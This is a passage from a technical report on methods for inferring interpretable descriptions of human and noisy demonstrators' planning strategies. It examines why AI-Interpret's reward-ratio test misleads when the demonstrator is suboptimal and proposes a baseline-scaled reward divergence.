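Suppose a demonstration that visits both A and B costs 10, and δ is 0.25. The formula "visit A or B" fits the demonstration. But if a path that visits only A costs 6, it is below the threshold of 8, and the demonstrator would be unlikely to have wasted so much effort if the goal were only to visit A or B. The loop therefore rejects the formula and tries stricter ones, such as "visit A and B". If the planner is complete and the other assumptions hold, the loop ends with the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations.

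To set δ, Chou and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator repeat the task and estimating the lowest possible cost from the distribution of observed costs. In a simulated test with 25 imperfect paths, the lowest observed cost was 3.274 and the true optimum was 3.25. The method estimated the optimum at 3.248, giving a δ of 0.008 instead of the true 0.007. Chou and colleagues want a slight overestimate of δ because too low a value can make the loop reject the true formula, but a value that is too high lets overly permissive formulas pass.

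Their most relevant experiment used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, whose costs could be up to 70 per cent above the optimum. A simulated robot arm had to press the button on a tap, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright once grasped. The loop found the true formula on its third attempt, and each attempt took about 30 minutes. The first two candidate formulas didn't specify whether the button or the cup came first, which became clear when the planner found lower-cost paths that went to the cup first. A planner could then use the final formula to complete the task from new starting positions.

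The method tolerates inefficiency, but it assumes that every demonstration succeeds and that the demonstrator's wasted effort stays within a known limit. A systematic habit can break the second assumption. Suppose we apply the method to the participant who inspects the three near nodes, with the fees as the cost. A path without inspections costs 0, which is less than 3 / (1 + δ) for every possible δ. The loop would therefore always reject the correct conclusion, that the rules require no inspections, and would treat some of the participant's habit as part of the task.

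### Fitting programs to noisy demonstrations

Researchers who want to describe a demonstrator's usual behavior need a method that discounts mistakes. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) do this in *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* with PLUNDER, an algorithm that generates small programs with probabilistic conditions. They group it with methods for replicating a demonstrator precisely, rather than methods that infer a reward function in order to improve on the demonstrator.

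One of their examples is a car that drives from one stop sign to the next. At every moment the driver is doing one of three things: accelerating, holding a steady speed or braking. The program contains a condition for each change from one to another, and a condition typically has the form of a logistic curve:

P(start braking) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

Let x be the estimated stopping distance minus the distance left to the sign, in metres. If x₀ = 0 and k = 0.5, the probability of starting to brake at a given time step is 0.27 when the car still has 2 metres to spare, 0.5 at the last safe moment and 0.73 when it is 2 metres too late. x₀ captures the driver's habit, and k captures how consistently the driver keeps to it. For a driver who always brakes about 5 metres too late, PLUNDER would produce a program with x₀ = 5, which describes the error accurately but does not correct it.

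The recordings contain the car's speed and acceleration but no labels for which of the three actions the driver had chosen. PLUNDER fills in the labels by expectation maximisation (EM), a standard technique for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. EM alternates between estimating the missing data from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates.

- In the first step, PLUNDER uses its current program to sample many possible sequences of labels and favours those that agree with the recorded accelerations.
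- In the second step, it looks for a program that makes the sampled labels probable, with a penalty for length. To keep the search manageable, it tries only small edits of the current program, such as adding a condition, deleting one or replacing an AND with an OR, and then tunes the numbers in each candidate.

The first program changes action with probability 0.1 whatever the situation. In the tests, PLUNDER settled on a final program within ten rounds.

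Xin and colleagues ran these tests on three driving tasks and two robot arm tasks. They wrote a reference policy for each task, generated 20 to 30 demonstrations from it, and added random disturbances. PLUNDER's programs gave the right action label 95 per cent of the time on demonstrations held back for testing, 19 per cent better than the next best method and 2.7 per cent below the reference policies. They completed the tasks in 90 per cent of attempts. LDIPS, an earlier program-writing method that cannot represent chance, was clearly less accurate.

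The test suited PLUNDER because the reference policies were themselves probabilistic and the errors were random. The researchers also had people demonstrate two of the driving tasks with joysticks. PLUNDER outperformed the other methods by a larger margin on these demonstrations, but its programs were about twice as long. The program for overtaking in traffic grew from 96 elements to 196, which makes it hard for a person to read.

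### Turning people's clicks into clean demonstrations

PLUNDER deals with noise while it writes the program, whereas Human-Interpret deals with most of it beforehand by replacing the participants with a few less noisy artificial demonstrators and passing those to AI-Interpret. In the benchmark data, 180 participants each played 30 episodes, producing 5,400 sequences of clicks. Some participants received no feedback, some received it on their first move, and others received it on every click to teach them the optimal strategy, so a single short rule is unlikely to describe them all.

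**Grouping the sequences.** Human-Interpret first sorts the sequences into clusters and represents each cluster by a softmax policy,

π(a | s) = exp(w · f(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(w · f(s, b)).

The vector f(s, a) lists 19 features of an action, including whether the node is a leaf, how many of its siblings the person has already inspected and what stopping now would earn. The vector w holds one weight per feature, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. If "is a leaf" has a weight of 2, clicking a leaf is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as clicking a non-leaf node whose other features are identical.

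EM finds the clusters. The missing information this time is which cluster each sequence belongs to, so the algorithm alternates between assigning sequences to policies and adjusting the weights. (The objective that Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder print simply adds up the action probabilities over all sequences and clusters. This is probably loose notation, since every cluster would then have the same best weights.)

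Grouping loses the differences between members of a cluster and any pattern that the 19 features cannot express. It preserves changes of strategy because it sorts sequences rather than people, so a participant who starts with the near nodes and later learns to search the leaves can contribute to two clusters.

**Keeping the most probable actions.** A softmax policy gives every action some probability, including actions that members of the cluster took only by accident. Human-Interpret therefore keeps only the action or actions with the highest probability in each state, makes them equally likely, and sets the probability of all others to zero. If each of the six blank leaves has a probability of 0.15 and every other action has less, the cleaned policy chooses each leaf with probability 1/6. This step removes accidental actions, but it also removes genuine variety, such as a tendency to click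 on a near node one time in five.

The program then simulates new episodes with the cleaned policy and passes them to AI-Interpret in place of the recorded clicks. The benchmark used 128 click sequences per cluster. A cluster that follows the leaf formula makes 3.29 inspections per episode on average and then stops, so 128 episodes yield about 550 demonstrations, each a single state–action pair.

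Simulation gives small clusters as many episodes as large ones and smooths out chance variation in the sample. It also removes the states that follow from mistakes. A person who clicks a near node by mistake has to continue from a state in which that node's reward is known. The cleaned policy for a leaf-searching cluster never reaches such a state, so the formula does not have to cover it.

**Choosing the negative examples.** AI-Interpret takes its negative examples from actions that are worse than the best one under the policy it interprets. Actions should therefore be judged against the cleaned policy, not the optimal policy for the task. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder do not say this explicitly, but they describe the negative examples as suboptimal actions, and they call a cluster's most probable actions its optimal ones when they define the cleaned policy.

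The choice matters most when the strategy is poor. If a cluster's strategy is to inspect only near nodes, the positive examples at the start of an episode are clicks on the three near nodes, and the negative examples are clicks on the other nine nodes and the decision to stop. If the labels came from the optimal policy, clicks on near nodes would also be negative examples, and the search would have to find a formula that both allows and forbids them. Labels from the cleaned policy avoid this conflict, so the formula can reproduce the strategy's mistakes.

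**Choosing the number of clusters.** Human-Interpret runs the whole procedure for each number of clusters from 1 to 20. It picks the number with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, and excludes any number that leaves a cluster without a description. This step goes back to the people's own clicks, measuring fit by how well the finished descriptions predict them. Each description has an error rate ε, much like the one Silver and colleagues added to their likelihood. The person chooses among the actions the description allows with probability 1 − ε, and among those it forbids with probability ε.

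With the leaf formula and ε = 0.1, each of the six leaves has a probability of 0.9/6 = 0.15 at the start of an episode, and each of the seven other actions has a probability of 0.1/7 ≈ 0.014. A stray click on a near node therefore makes the sequence less probable but not impossible.

### How the cleaned policy differs from the people

The interpreted policy is a simplified model of a group, and it may earn much more or much less than the group's members. The participants who search the leaves but sometimes give up show how large the difference can be. Suppose every member of a cluster has the same probability q of giving up before each click, and the softmax policy reproduces this behaviour exactly.

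| Chance of giving up, q | Probability of each leaf at the start | Cleaned policy | People's expected reward | Cleaned policy's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | Inspect leaves until a 48 appears | 31.81 | 39.68 |
| 20% | 13.3% | Never inspect anything | 25.37 | 0 |

With q = 10 per cent, cleaning removes the lapses and leaves the strategy, as intended, and the cleaned policy earns almost 8 points more than the people. With q = 20 per cent, people still start by clicking on a leaf 80 per cent of the time, but that 80 per cent is split among six equally good leaves. Stopping, at 20 per cent, is therefore the most probable single action, and the cleaned policy stops at once in every episode.

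The switch happens when q exceeds (1 − q)/6, or when q is above 1/7, about 14 per cent. For people who click on any of the 12 nodes at random, the threshold is 1/13, less than 8 per cent. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent clicks before comparing them with stopping would avoid the problem, but the published rule compares single actions.

Something similar may have happened in the benchmark, where Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder found that the description "Do not click" matched its cluster's softmax policy perfectly but fitted the people in the cluster poorly. They suspect that the cluster's behaviour was too diverse for one softmax policy to capture. The calculation above shows that the same mismatch can arise even when everyone in a cluster behaves alike.

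## Why a reward ratio misleads when the demonstrator is suboptimal

Two policies that choose the same actions with the same probabilities earn the same expected reward, so a large gap in reward proves that a formula does not describe its demonstrator. The reward ratio test detects such a gap only when the formula earns too little, because the test sets a minimum, α, but no maximum. An optimal demonstrator makes a maximum unnecessary, since no policy can earn more. But when the demonstrator is a poor planner, a formula can earn much more than the demonstrator and still pass.

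Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder encountered this problem when they adapted AI-Interpret to human planning. In their example, the interpreted policy earns R, the optimal policy earns 100R, and a formula's policy earns 50R. The reward ratio is 50, so the formula passes at any sensible aspiration value, even though it approximates the interpreted policy poorly.

The planning task has a similar pair of strategies. A participant who inspects one near node and then takes the best path earns 0.5 points per episode, and the optimum is about 80 times as high. A formula that inspects one leaf earns 17 points, so its reward ratio is 34. The formula would pass as a description of this participant by that measure, even though the participant never inspects a leaf.

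### How large a gap the test accepts

Let q = J(π)/J* be the interpreted policy's share of the optimal reward, and assume for now that it is positive. A formula passes if

J(π_f) ≥ α × J(π) = αqJ*.

No policy can earn more than J*, so the test accepts every reward from αqJ* up to J*. The interpreted policy itself earns qJ*. An accepted formula can therefore earn up to (1 − α)qJ* less than the interpreted policy, or up to (1 − q)J* more. As a share of J*, the largest accepted gap is the greater of

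(1 − α)q and 1 − q.

With α = 0.7, this gives:

| q | Lowest accepted reward | Largest accepted shortfall | Largest accepted excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 J* | 0.3 J* | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 J* | 0.15 J* | 0.5 J* |
| 0.01 | 0.007 J* | 0.003 J* | 0.99 J* |

In the 100R example (last row), the test rejects a formula because it earns less than the demonstrator by 0.4 per cent of J*, but accepts one that earns more by 99 per cent of J*.

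A stricter α does not help, because the excess, 1 − q, does not depend on it. A researcher might set α to 0.95 to accept only formulas within 5 per cent of J*. The test works as intended if the demonstrator earns at least 95 per cent of the optimal reward. In the experiment by Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, the median participant who planned without help earned 83 per cent. For a demonstrator at that level, an α of 0.95 allows a shortfall of 1.7 points per episode and an excess of 6.7.

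### Four participants who plan badly

Suppose four participants each follow a poor strategy without slips, so each interpreted policy exactly matches what the participant does. With α = 0.7, the test treats them as follows.

| Participant's strategy | Expected reward | Formulas that pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 17 | Those earning 11.9 or more | "Leaves until a 48 appears" passes with a ratio of 2.33 |
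| Three near and three middle nodes | 0.094 | Those earning 0.066 or more | The optimal policy passes with a ratio of about 426 |
| No inspection | 0 | The ratio is undefined | Even "Do not click" has no ratio |
| Three near nodes | −0.375 | Those earning −0.26 or less | "Leaves until a 48 appears" fails with a ratio of −106 |

For the participant who inspects one leaf, an accurate formula has a ratio of 1 and passes the test. Formulas for inspecting two leaves, all six leaves, or all 12 nodes on the map also pass, the last with a ratio of 1.96. The test therefore gives a researcher no reason to prefer the accurate formula.

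The reward ratio is more misleading for the participant who inspects the near and middle nodes. Only two of the strategies listed at the start of the report fail as descriptions of this participant: inspecting nothing and inspecting the three near nodes. Both earn within half a point of the participant. All the other strategies pass, even though they inspect leaves and earn at least 17 points more than the participant.

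Anyone who does not plan at all has an expected reward of zero, so this case is not rare. In a typical run on the benchmark data, Human-Interpret's description "Do not click" had a frequency of 22.6 per cent. Writing the test as J(π_f) ≥ αJ(π) avoids dividing by zero, but the right-hand side is then zero for someone who never clicks, and any formula that doesn't lose points passes as a description of that person.

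Because the participant's reward is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. If J(π_f)/(−0.375) must be at least 0.7, then J(π_f) must be at most −0.26. The leaf formula fails, as it should, but so does a rule that inspects two near nodes instead of three, which differs from the participant's strategy by only one click per episode. That rule earns 0.375 points, so its ratio is −1. A formula that earned less than the participant would pass, no matter how much less.

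Removing the division from the test does not help either. The minimum would be 0.7 × (−0.375) = −0.26, and the accurate formula, which earns −0.375, would fall below it. This case also occurs in real data. In 21 runs on the benchmark, the instruction that Human-Interpret produced for three clusters was to click every near node and nothing else.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the experimenters gave every participant 100 points at the start of each episode. Nobody would have a reason to plan differently, since the bonus is the same whatever they click. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point about potential shaping, which adds rewards along the route that change the total from any given starting state by a fixed amount. This shifts the value of every policy equally, so the ranking of policies stays the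 same.

The bonus does change the reward ratio. When "no inspection" is used to describe the participant who inspects one leaf, the bonus raises the ratio from 0/17 = 0 to 100/117 = 0.85, so the formula passes instead of failing. A larger bonus would move every ratio closer to 1, until all formulas passed for all demonstrators.

The same problem arises with optimal demonstrators. With the bonus, the optimal policy earns 139.97 points and doing nothing earns 100, so the ratio is 0.71. At α = 0.7, AI-Interpret's test would accept "Do not click" as a description of optimal planning. The test worked in the original experiments partly because zero was what people earned without planning. Many other tasks have no such natural zero. For example, if a robot loses a point for every second it takes, all of its policies may have negative rewards.

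Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, as when converting points into cents, doesn't change their ratio because the factor cancels. But the ratio does depend on what counts as zero reward, so a researcher has to decide that before the ratio is meaningful.

### Dividing by a noisy number

The figures so far are exact, but the search usually relies on estimates from rollouts. In the benchmark, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder used 10,000 rollouts per formula. For the participant who inspects the near and middle nodes, scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the average of 10,000 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.05, which is about half the expected reward of 0.094.

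An error of that size is trivial in points, but it changes the ratio substantially because the participant's estimated reward is the denominator. If that estimate is one standard error too high, the ratio for the optimal policy falls from 426 to about 280. If it is one standard error too low, the ratio rises to about 875. In about one run in 40, the estimate is negative and the inequality reverses.

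The noise affects the accurate formula most. If the program estimates the participant's reward from one set of rollouts and the formula's reward from another, both estimates vary around 0.094. Their ratio falls below 0.7 in about a third of runs, so the test would reject a perfect description that often, while it accepted the optimal policy in about 97 per cent of runs.

Statisticians have long known that an estimated ratio is unreliable when its denominator is noisy and too close to zero, a problem that Franz (2007) explains to psychologists and neuroscientists in *Ratios*. Fieller's method, the classic way to calculate confidence limits for a ratio, gives a finite interval only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Here a denominator estimate of 0.094 would be 1.95 standard errors above zero, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per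 cent confidence set for the ratio would therefore have no upper limit.

A different statistical method would not solve the problem. Franz cites a result that any method that always gives finite confidence limits can miss its intended confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) demonstrates this kind of failure with simulations of the delta method, a common approximation. When the denominator's expected value is close to zero, the delta method's intervals can contain the true ratio less often than they should, and correcting this may take a very large sample.

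More rollouts help when the expected reward is small but not zero. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of 0.094 would take about 264,000 rollouts. When the expected reward is exactly zero, no number of rollouts is enough. If the program scores each episode by the actual rewards on the path rather than by their expected sum, the average for a participant who never clicks is a small random number above or below zero, and so is the average for the formula "Do not click". Their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no expected value and doesn't get narrower as more episodes go into each average. Although the formula is exactly right, it would pass at α = 0.7 only about 31 per cent of the time.

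The most obvious fix, adding a maximum, also fails when the denominator is small. A researcher could require the ratio to lie between 0.7 and 1/0.7 = 1.43. This works well for the participant who inspects one leaf, because only formulas earning between 11.9 and 24.3 points pass, and even the rule that inspects two leaves fails. But for the participant who earns 0.094, the accepted range is 0.066 to 0.134, which is narrower than two standard errors, so the accurate formula would pass in little more than a third of runs. A maximum also doesn't fix the problems caused by zero or negative rewards, or by added constants.

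### How the search adds to the problem

Ideally, a formula that plans much better than the demonstrator would never reach the reward test, because the search first scores formulas on the recorded choices. The participant who inspects one leaf stops after finding −24, but the leaf formula allows only further inspections at that point. The stop therefore has probability zero under the formula, and so does the participant's whole record.

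The search often removes demonstrations, and those it removes lose that protection. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder calculated that AI-Interpret used only 67 per cent of the demonstrations it received in the benchmark.

Suppose the data for the one-leaf strategy include a few odd clicks that no predicate can describe. The search fails and starts removing groups, beginning with the one with the lowest value. That group is not necessarily the one that caused the failure, so the search may remove the stops before the odd clicks. When both are gone, only the first click of each episode remains, and it is always on a leaf. The following formulas fit those clicks equally well because they all allow the same six leaves at the start of an episode.

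| Formula | Expected reward | Reward ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Not inspected AND is a leaf AND nothing inspected yet | 17 | 1 |
| Not inspected AND is a leaf | 36.97 | 2.17 |
| Not inspected AND is a leaf AND no 48 seen yet | 39.68 | 2.33 |

If the search produces all three formulas as candidates, the tolerance δ determines which ones are kept. With δ = 0.025, the minimum ratio is 2.31, just below the best ratio, so only the last formula passes. The algorithm discards the accurate formula before comparing any ratio with α, so changing α cannot recover it.

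When the demonstrator is optimal, this filter is useful because it removes formulas that lose too much reward, and a formula that earns less than the optimal policy is also a worse description of it. When the demonstrator plans poorly, the filter keeps the formulas that earn the most, even if they earn more because they differ from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's expected reward is negative, the formulas that earn the least have the highest ratios, so the filter keeps those instead.

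The filter also narrows as the demonstrator's reward falls, which makes the algorithm less able to favor simple formulas. Its width in points is δ × J(π), which is 1 point for the optimal policy and 0.4 for the participant who inspects one leaf. For the participant who earns 0.094, it is 0.002 points, far less than the error in the estimates. The algorithm is supposed to choose the shortest of several formulas with nearly equal rewards, but a filter that narrow will often leave only one.

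In the example, the surviving formula has a ratio of 2.33, so the algorithm accepts it and ends the search without looking for a formula whose reward is closer to the demonstrator's. Rejecting the formula would not have restored the stops, because the algorithm only removes data. But a rejection could have led a researcher to conclude that the vocabulary is inadequate, which is a fixable problem, while an acceptance gives no sign that anything went wrong.

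A similar loss of stops probably occurred in the benchmark. One of the five strategies in the final output inspected all the leaves, taking neighbouring ones together. It resembled a strategy that researchers had found by hand, but it lacked the rule for stopping early. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder attribute this to the removal of demonstrations that the vocabulary could not describe. They had already replaced the ratio test by then, so the ratio itself did not cause the error. The difference in reward can be small in such a case, since inspecting all six leaves earns only 2.7 points less than stopping at the first leaf worth 48.

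### Where a ratio is the right test

A test with no maximum ratio is right for a researcher who wants to do better than the demonstrator. The participant who inspects one leaf earns 17 points, and this researcher would count a formula with a ratio of 2.33 as a success. Setting α = 1 requires the formula to match or beat the demonstrator, while α = 0.9 allows a loss of 10 per cent, which may be worth accepting for a shorter rule.

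Research on safe exploration uses ratios in this way. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any time. They model this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the reward of the one it picks. One option is the existing website. At every moment, the learner's total reward so far must be at least 1 − α times what the existing website would have earned. (Their α is the permitted loss, so it corresponds to one minus AI-Interpret's.)

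The requirement sets only a minimum, and reward above it builds up like a budget. Suppose the existing website earns 0.5 per round on average and α is 0.1, so the learner needs an average of 0.45. Each round with the existing website then adds an average of 0.05 to the budget. Trying a new design that turns out to earn 0.2 uses up 0.25, or five rounds of savings. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, tries a promising new option only when a cautious estimate shows that the budget would stay positive, and otherwise goes back to the existing website.

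Later work kept the requirement as a minimum but made it stricter. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay above a threshold in every episode, so a learner cannot offset a bad episode with good ones. The threshold comes from a baseline policy that may be suboptimal but is good enough to rely on. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the action chosen in each round to earn at least 1 − α times the baseline action's reward.

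Even for this purpose, the baseline's reward has to be positive. If the existing website loses 10 per round, 90 per cent of its reward is −9, so keeping it would violate the requirement. Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The ratio is also a reasonable check on descriptions of demonstrators who are close to optimal, provided that the task's reward has a meaningful zero. At q = 0.95 and α = 0.7, an accepted description can exceed the demonstrator's reward by at most 5 per cent of J* and fall short of it by at most 28.5 per cent of J*. The ratio's lack of an upper limit then matters less than the choice of α. This covers AI-Interpret's original use, and it would cover a well-trained program that falls slightly short of the best possible policy. However, a researcher needs at least an estimate of J* to know that a demonstrator is close to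 optimal, and with that estimate there is no need to divide by the demonstrator's reward.

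## Measuring the reward gap against the optimal policy

With a value for J*, a researcher can subtract one reward from the other and judge the gap against the best reward the task offers. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder made this change in Human-Interpret. They call the result a formula's divergence. The longer name "reward divergence" avoids confusion with the distances between probability distributions that statisticians also call divergences:

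reward divergence = (J(π_f) − J(π)) / J*

A formula passes if its reward divergence is at most the tolerance, τ. In the benchmark, the optimal policy's reward, J*, was 39.97 and τ was 0.2, so the permitted gap was 0.2 × 39.97, or about 8 points per episode. That is nearly half of the 17 points that a chooser gains by inspecting a single leaf.

Their text also calls this tolerance α and refers readers to AI-Interpret, where α is the lowest acceptable reward ratio. Anyone who reused AI-Interpret's value of 0.7 would accept gaps of 28 points.

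J(π) is the reward of the cleaned policy, not the average score of the participants in the cluster. For participants who search the leaves but have a 10 per cent chance of giving up before each click, the leaf formula has a reward divergence of 0 from the cleaned policy. Its divergence from the participants' own average of 31.81 points would be 0.197, and it would only just pass.

### A denominator that belongs to the task

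J* depends on the rewards, the fee and the shape of the map, not on who is planning. A gap of 8 points therefore gives a divergence of 0.2 whether the demonstrator earns 30 points or loses less than one. The ratio test used the demonstrator's own reward as the scale, which shrank as the planning got worse.

For the participant who inspects one leaf and earns 17 points, the results are as follows.

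| Formula | Expected reward | Reward divergence | Result at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 17 | 0 | Accepted |
| Two leaves | 26.5 | 0.24 | Rejected |
| All 12 nodes | 33.35 | 0.41 | Rejected |
| All six leaves | 36.97 | 0.50 | Rejected |
| Leaves until a 48 appears | 39.68 | 0.57 | Rejected |

All five formulas pass the ratio test at α = 0.7. Now only the accurate one does.

The formula that earns 50R when the interpreted policy earns R also fails now, because its divergence is (50R − R)/100R = 0.49, well above the tolerance.

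Dividing by J* also lets a researcher use one tolerance for tasks with different stakes. With τ = 0.2, the permitted gaps would be 8.0 points for the planning task with increasing variance, 6.0 for decreasing variance and 1.9 for constant variance.

### The missing absolute value

The "no inspection" formula earns 17 points less than the participant who inspects one leaf. The gap is more than twice the permitted size, but because the formula earns less, its divergence is −17/39.97 = −0.43. A negative number is always below τ, so the formula passes the test as printed.

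The problem is worse for people who plan well. A cluster that follows the leaf formula earns within 0.29 points of the optimum. No formula can earn 8 points more than that, so the test as printed would accept any formula as a description of the cluster. In the typical benchmark run, the two descriptions that search the leaves until a 48 appears had a combined frequency of 47.7 per cent, so the test would rule out no formula for almost half of the data.

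Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder probably did not intend this, but their wording leaves their intention unclear. Their verbal description of the numerator mentions the interpreted policy first and the formula's policy second. Subtracting in that order would reverse the sign, so the formula that earns 50R would pass with a divergence of −0.49, which would defeat the purpose of the change. Their parameter list defines the tolerance as "the maximum difference" between the two rewards, in proportion to J*. This suggests an absolute value, since a maximum difference usually limits both directions. The pseudocode in their preprint gives another description, "Maximum divergence from the expert", where the expert is the optimal policy. This must be loose wording, since an accurate description of the one-leaf participant is 0.57 away from the optimal policy and would fail.

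These are the three possible signs, with τ = 0.2:

| Numerator | "No inspection" for the one-leaf participant | "Leaves until a 48 appears" for the one-leaf participant | "Do not click" for an optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula minus interpreted policy, as printed | −0.43, passes | 0.57, fails | −1, passes |
| Interpreted policy minus formula | 0.43, fails | −0.57, passes | 1, fails |
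| Absolute value | 0.43, fails | 0.57, fails | 1, fails |

Only the absolute value gives the right result in all three cases, so researchers should use it:

|J(π_f) − J(π)| / J* ≤ τ

The text does not specify which version produced the benchmark results. The code is public in the InterpretableHumanPlanning repository, and anyone who reuses it should check which comparison it makes.

The absolute value also keeps the new test consistent with the old one. If the demonstrator is optimal, then J(π) = J*, and since no formula can earn more than J*,

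|J(π_f) − J*| / J* = 1 − J(π_f) / J* = 1 − reward ratio.

A divergence of at most τ is then the same as a reward ratio of at least 1 − τ, so τ = 1 − α. AI-Interpret's setting of α = 0.7 corresponds to τ = 0.3. Human-Interpret's benchmark setting of τ = 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.8, which is slightly stricter. It would have rejected AI-Interpret's flowchart for the constant-variance task, which earned 75 per cent of the optimal reward.

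### The four poor planners again

With the absolute value, the test treats all four of the participants who plan badly in a sensible way.

| Participant's strategy | Expected reward | Rewards that pass | Divergence of "leaves until a 48 appears" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 17 | 9.0 to 25.0 | 0.57 |
| Three near and three middle nodes | 0.094 | −7.9 to 8.1 | 0.99 |
| No inspection | 0 | −8.0 to 8.0 | 0.99 |
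| Three near nodes | −0.375 | −8.4 to 7.6 | 1.00 |

The accurate formula has a divergence of 0 in every row, and zero or negative rewards no longer need special treatment. But the last three ranges are almost the same, so each of these participants' strategies passes as a description of the other two. A test that compares only rewards cannot distinguish strategies that earn nearly the same reward, no matter how much the actions differ.

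Rollout noise is also much less of a problem for the gap than for the ratio. The hardest case for the ratio was a participant who never clicks, with episodes scored by the actual rewards on the path. Those scores have a standard deviation of 38.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 10,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.55 points, or 0.014 after dividing by 39.97. At τ = 0.2, the estimated gap for the formula "Do not click" would have to be off by more than 14 standard errors for the formula to fail, whereas the ratio test at α = 0.7 rejected it in more than two thirds of runs.

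Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder support the change from the reward ratio to reward divergence only with an arithmetic argument about a hypothetical case of R, 50R and 100R. They ran every benchmark test with reward divergence and never with the ratio, so their results don't show how many descriptions the change improved. Their output does include accurate descriptions of strategies that the ratio handles badly. "Do not click", which earns nothing, and the instruction to click every near node, which loses points, both matched the softmax policies of their clusters perfectly. A direct comparison would only require running the formula search twice on the same clusters, once with each test.

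### Measuring from a baseline

Reward divergence still depends on where the reward scale sets zero. Suppose again that the experimenters give everyone 100 points at the start of each episode. The bonus cancels in the numerator, but the denominator rises from 39.97 to 139.97. For the one-leaf participant, the divergence of the leaf formula falls from 0.57 to 22.68/139.97 = 0.16, so the formula passes. With a bonus of 160 points, the permitted gap reaches 40 points, and the optimal policy would pass as a description of someone who never clicks.

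An entry fee has the opposite effect. A fee of exactly 39.97 points makes J* zero and the divergence undefined. A fee of 50 points makes J* −10.03, and dividing the absolute gap by this negative number makes every divergence zero or negative, so every formula passes. Taking the absolute value of the whole fraction avoids that, but then τ = 0.2 permits a gap of 2 points instead of the 8 it permitted without the fee, even though the fee doesn't change how people plan.

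Both problems disappear if the denominator is also a difference between two rewards. Let π₀ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or choosing actions at random. The scaled version is

|J(π_f) − J(π)| / (J* − J(π₀)).

Adding c to every policy's expected reward leaves the denominator unchanged, because (J* + c) − (J(π₀) + c) = J* − J(π₀). If all rewards are multiplied by a positive number, that factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, as it does in the unscaled version. The denominator is positive whenever the baseline is worse than the optimal policy, even if every reward in the task is negative.

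The unscaled version fails, for example, when a robot loses a point for every second it takes. Suppose the best possible policy takes 20 seconds (an expected reward of −20), the baseline 60 (−60), the demonstrator 45 (−45) and the formula's policy 25 (−25). The absolute gap between the formula and the demonstrator is 20 points. Dividing it by J* gives −1, so the formula passes although its policy is almost twice as fast as the demonstrator. The scaled version divides the gap by the 40 points between the best policy and the baseline, which gives 0.5, so the formula does not pass. A formula whose policy takes 43 seconds would have a scaled divergence of 2/40 = 0.05 and pass.

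This protection covers changes that add the same amount to every policy's expected reward, including potential shaping from a fixed starting state. It does not and should not cover a constant added to every action, because an extra point for every inspection would cancel the fee and make inspecting the whole map an optimal way to plan.

In the planning task, the natural baseline is to inspect nothing, which earns 0. The denominator is then 39.97 − 0, so all the divergences calculated so far stay the same. Human-Interpret's formula works well there because a reward of zero already corresponds to a sensible baseline.

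The choice of baseline still matters because it sets the size of the permitted gap. With "inspect all 12 nodes" as the baseline, the denominator would be only 6.62, and τ = 0.2 would permit a gap of 1.3 points. A baseline close to the optimum would again mean dividing by a small, noisy number. It is better to use a policy that needs no skill, and to choose it before running the search so that the choice cannot depend on which formulas pass.

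### How large the tolerance should be

Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder do not explain why they chose 0.2. They say the less obvious settings came from earlier simulations and experiments with AI-Interpret, where the equivalent tolerance was 0.3.

One way to choose τ is to list pairs of strategies that a description must not confuse and calculate the divergence between them. Here are some pairs for the planning task. (Inspecting three leaves earns 31.88 points, by the same arithmetic as before.)

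| What the participant does | Wrong description | Gap in points | Reward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | Two leaves | 9.50 | 0.24 |
| All 12 nodes | Leaves until a 48 appears | 6.33 | 0.16 |
| Two leaves | Three leaves | 5.38 | 0.13 |
| Leaves until a 48 appears | All six leaves | 2.71 | 0.07 |
| No inspection | Three near nodes | 0.38 | 0.01 |

At τ = 0.2, the test rejects only the first of these wrong descriptions. The second should worry a psychologist, because a participant who inspects the whole map every time, wasting many clicks on near and middle nodes, could be described as planning near-optimally. The permitted gap of 8 points is large compared with the distance between this participant and the optimum, so the test, like the ratio test, has no effective upper limit here. The same applies to any demonstrator who earns more than about 32 points.

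The fourth pair resembles the benchmark's one false strategy, which inspected all the leaves and lacked the rule for stopping early. If the interpreted policy stopped at the first 48, the faulty description was only 0.07 away from it, and the test could not have rejected that description at τ = 0.2.

With τ = 0.05, the test would reject the first four wrong descriptions. The last pair, "no inspection" and "three near nodes", is too close to separate with any practical tolerance. A tolerance small enough to do so would also reject harmless simplifications of better strategies.

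Rollout error limits how small τ can be. If the two averages come from independent sets of n rollouts, with standard deviations σ_f and σ, the standard error of the divergence is

√(σ_f² + σ²) / (J* × √n).

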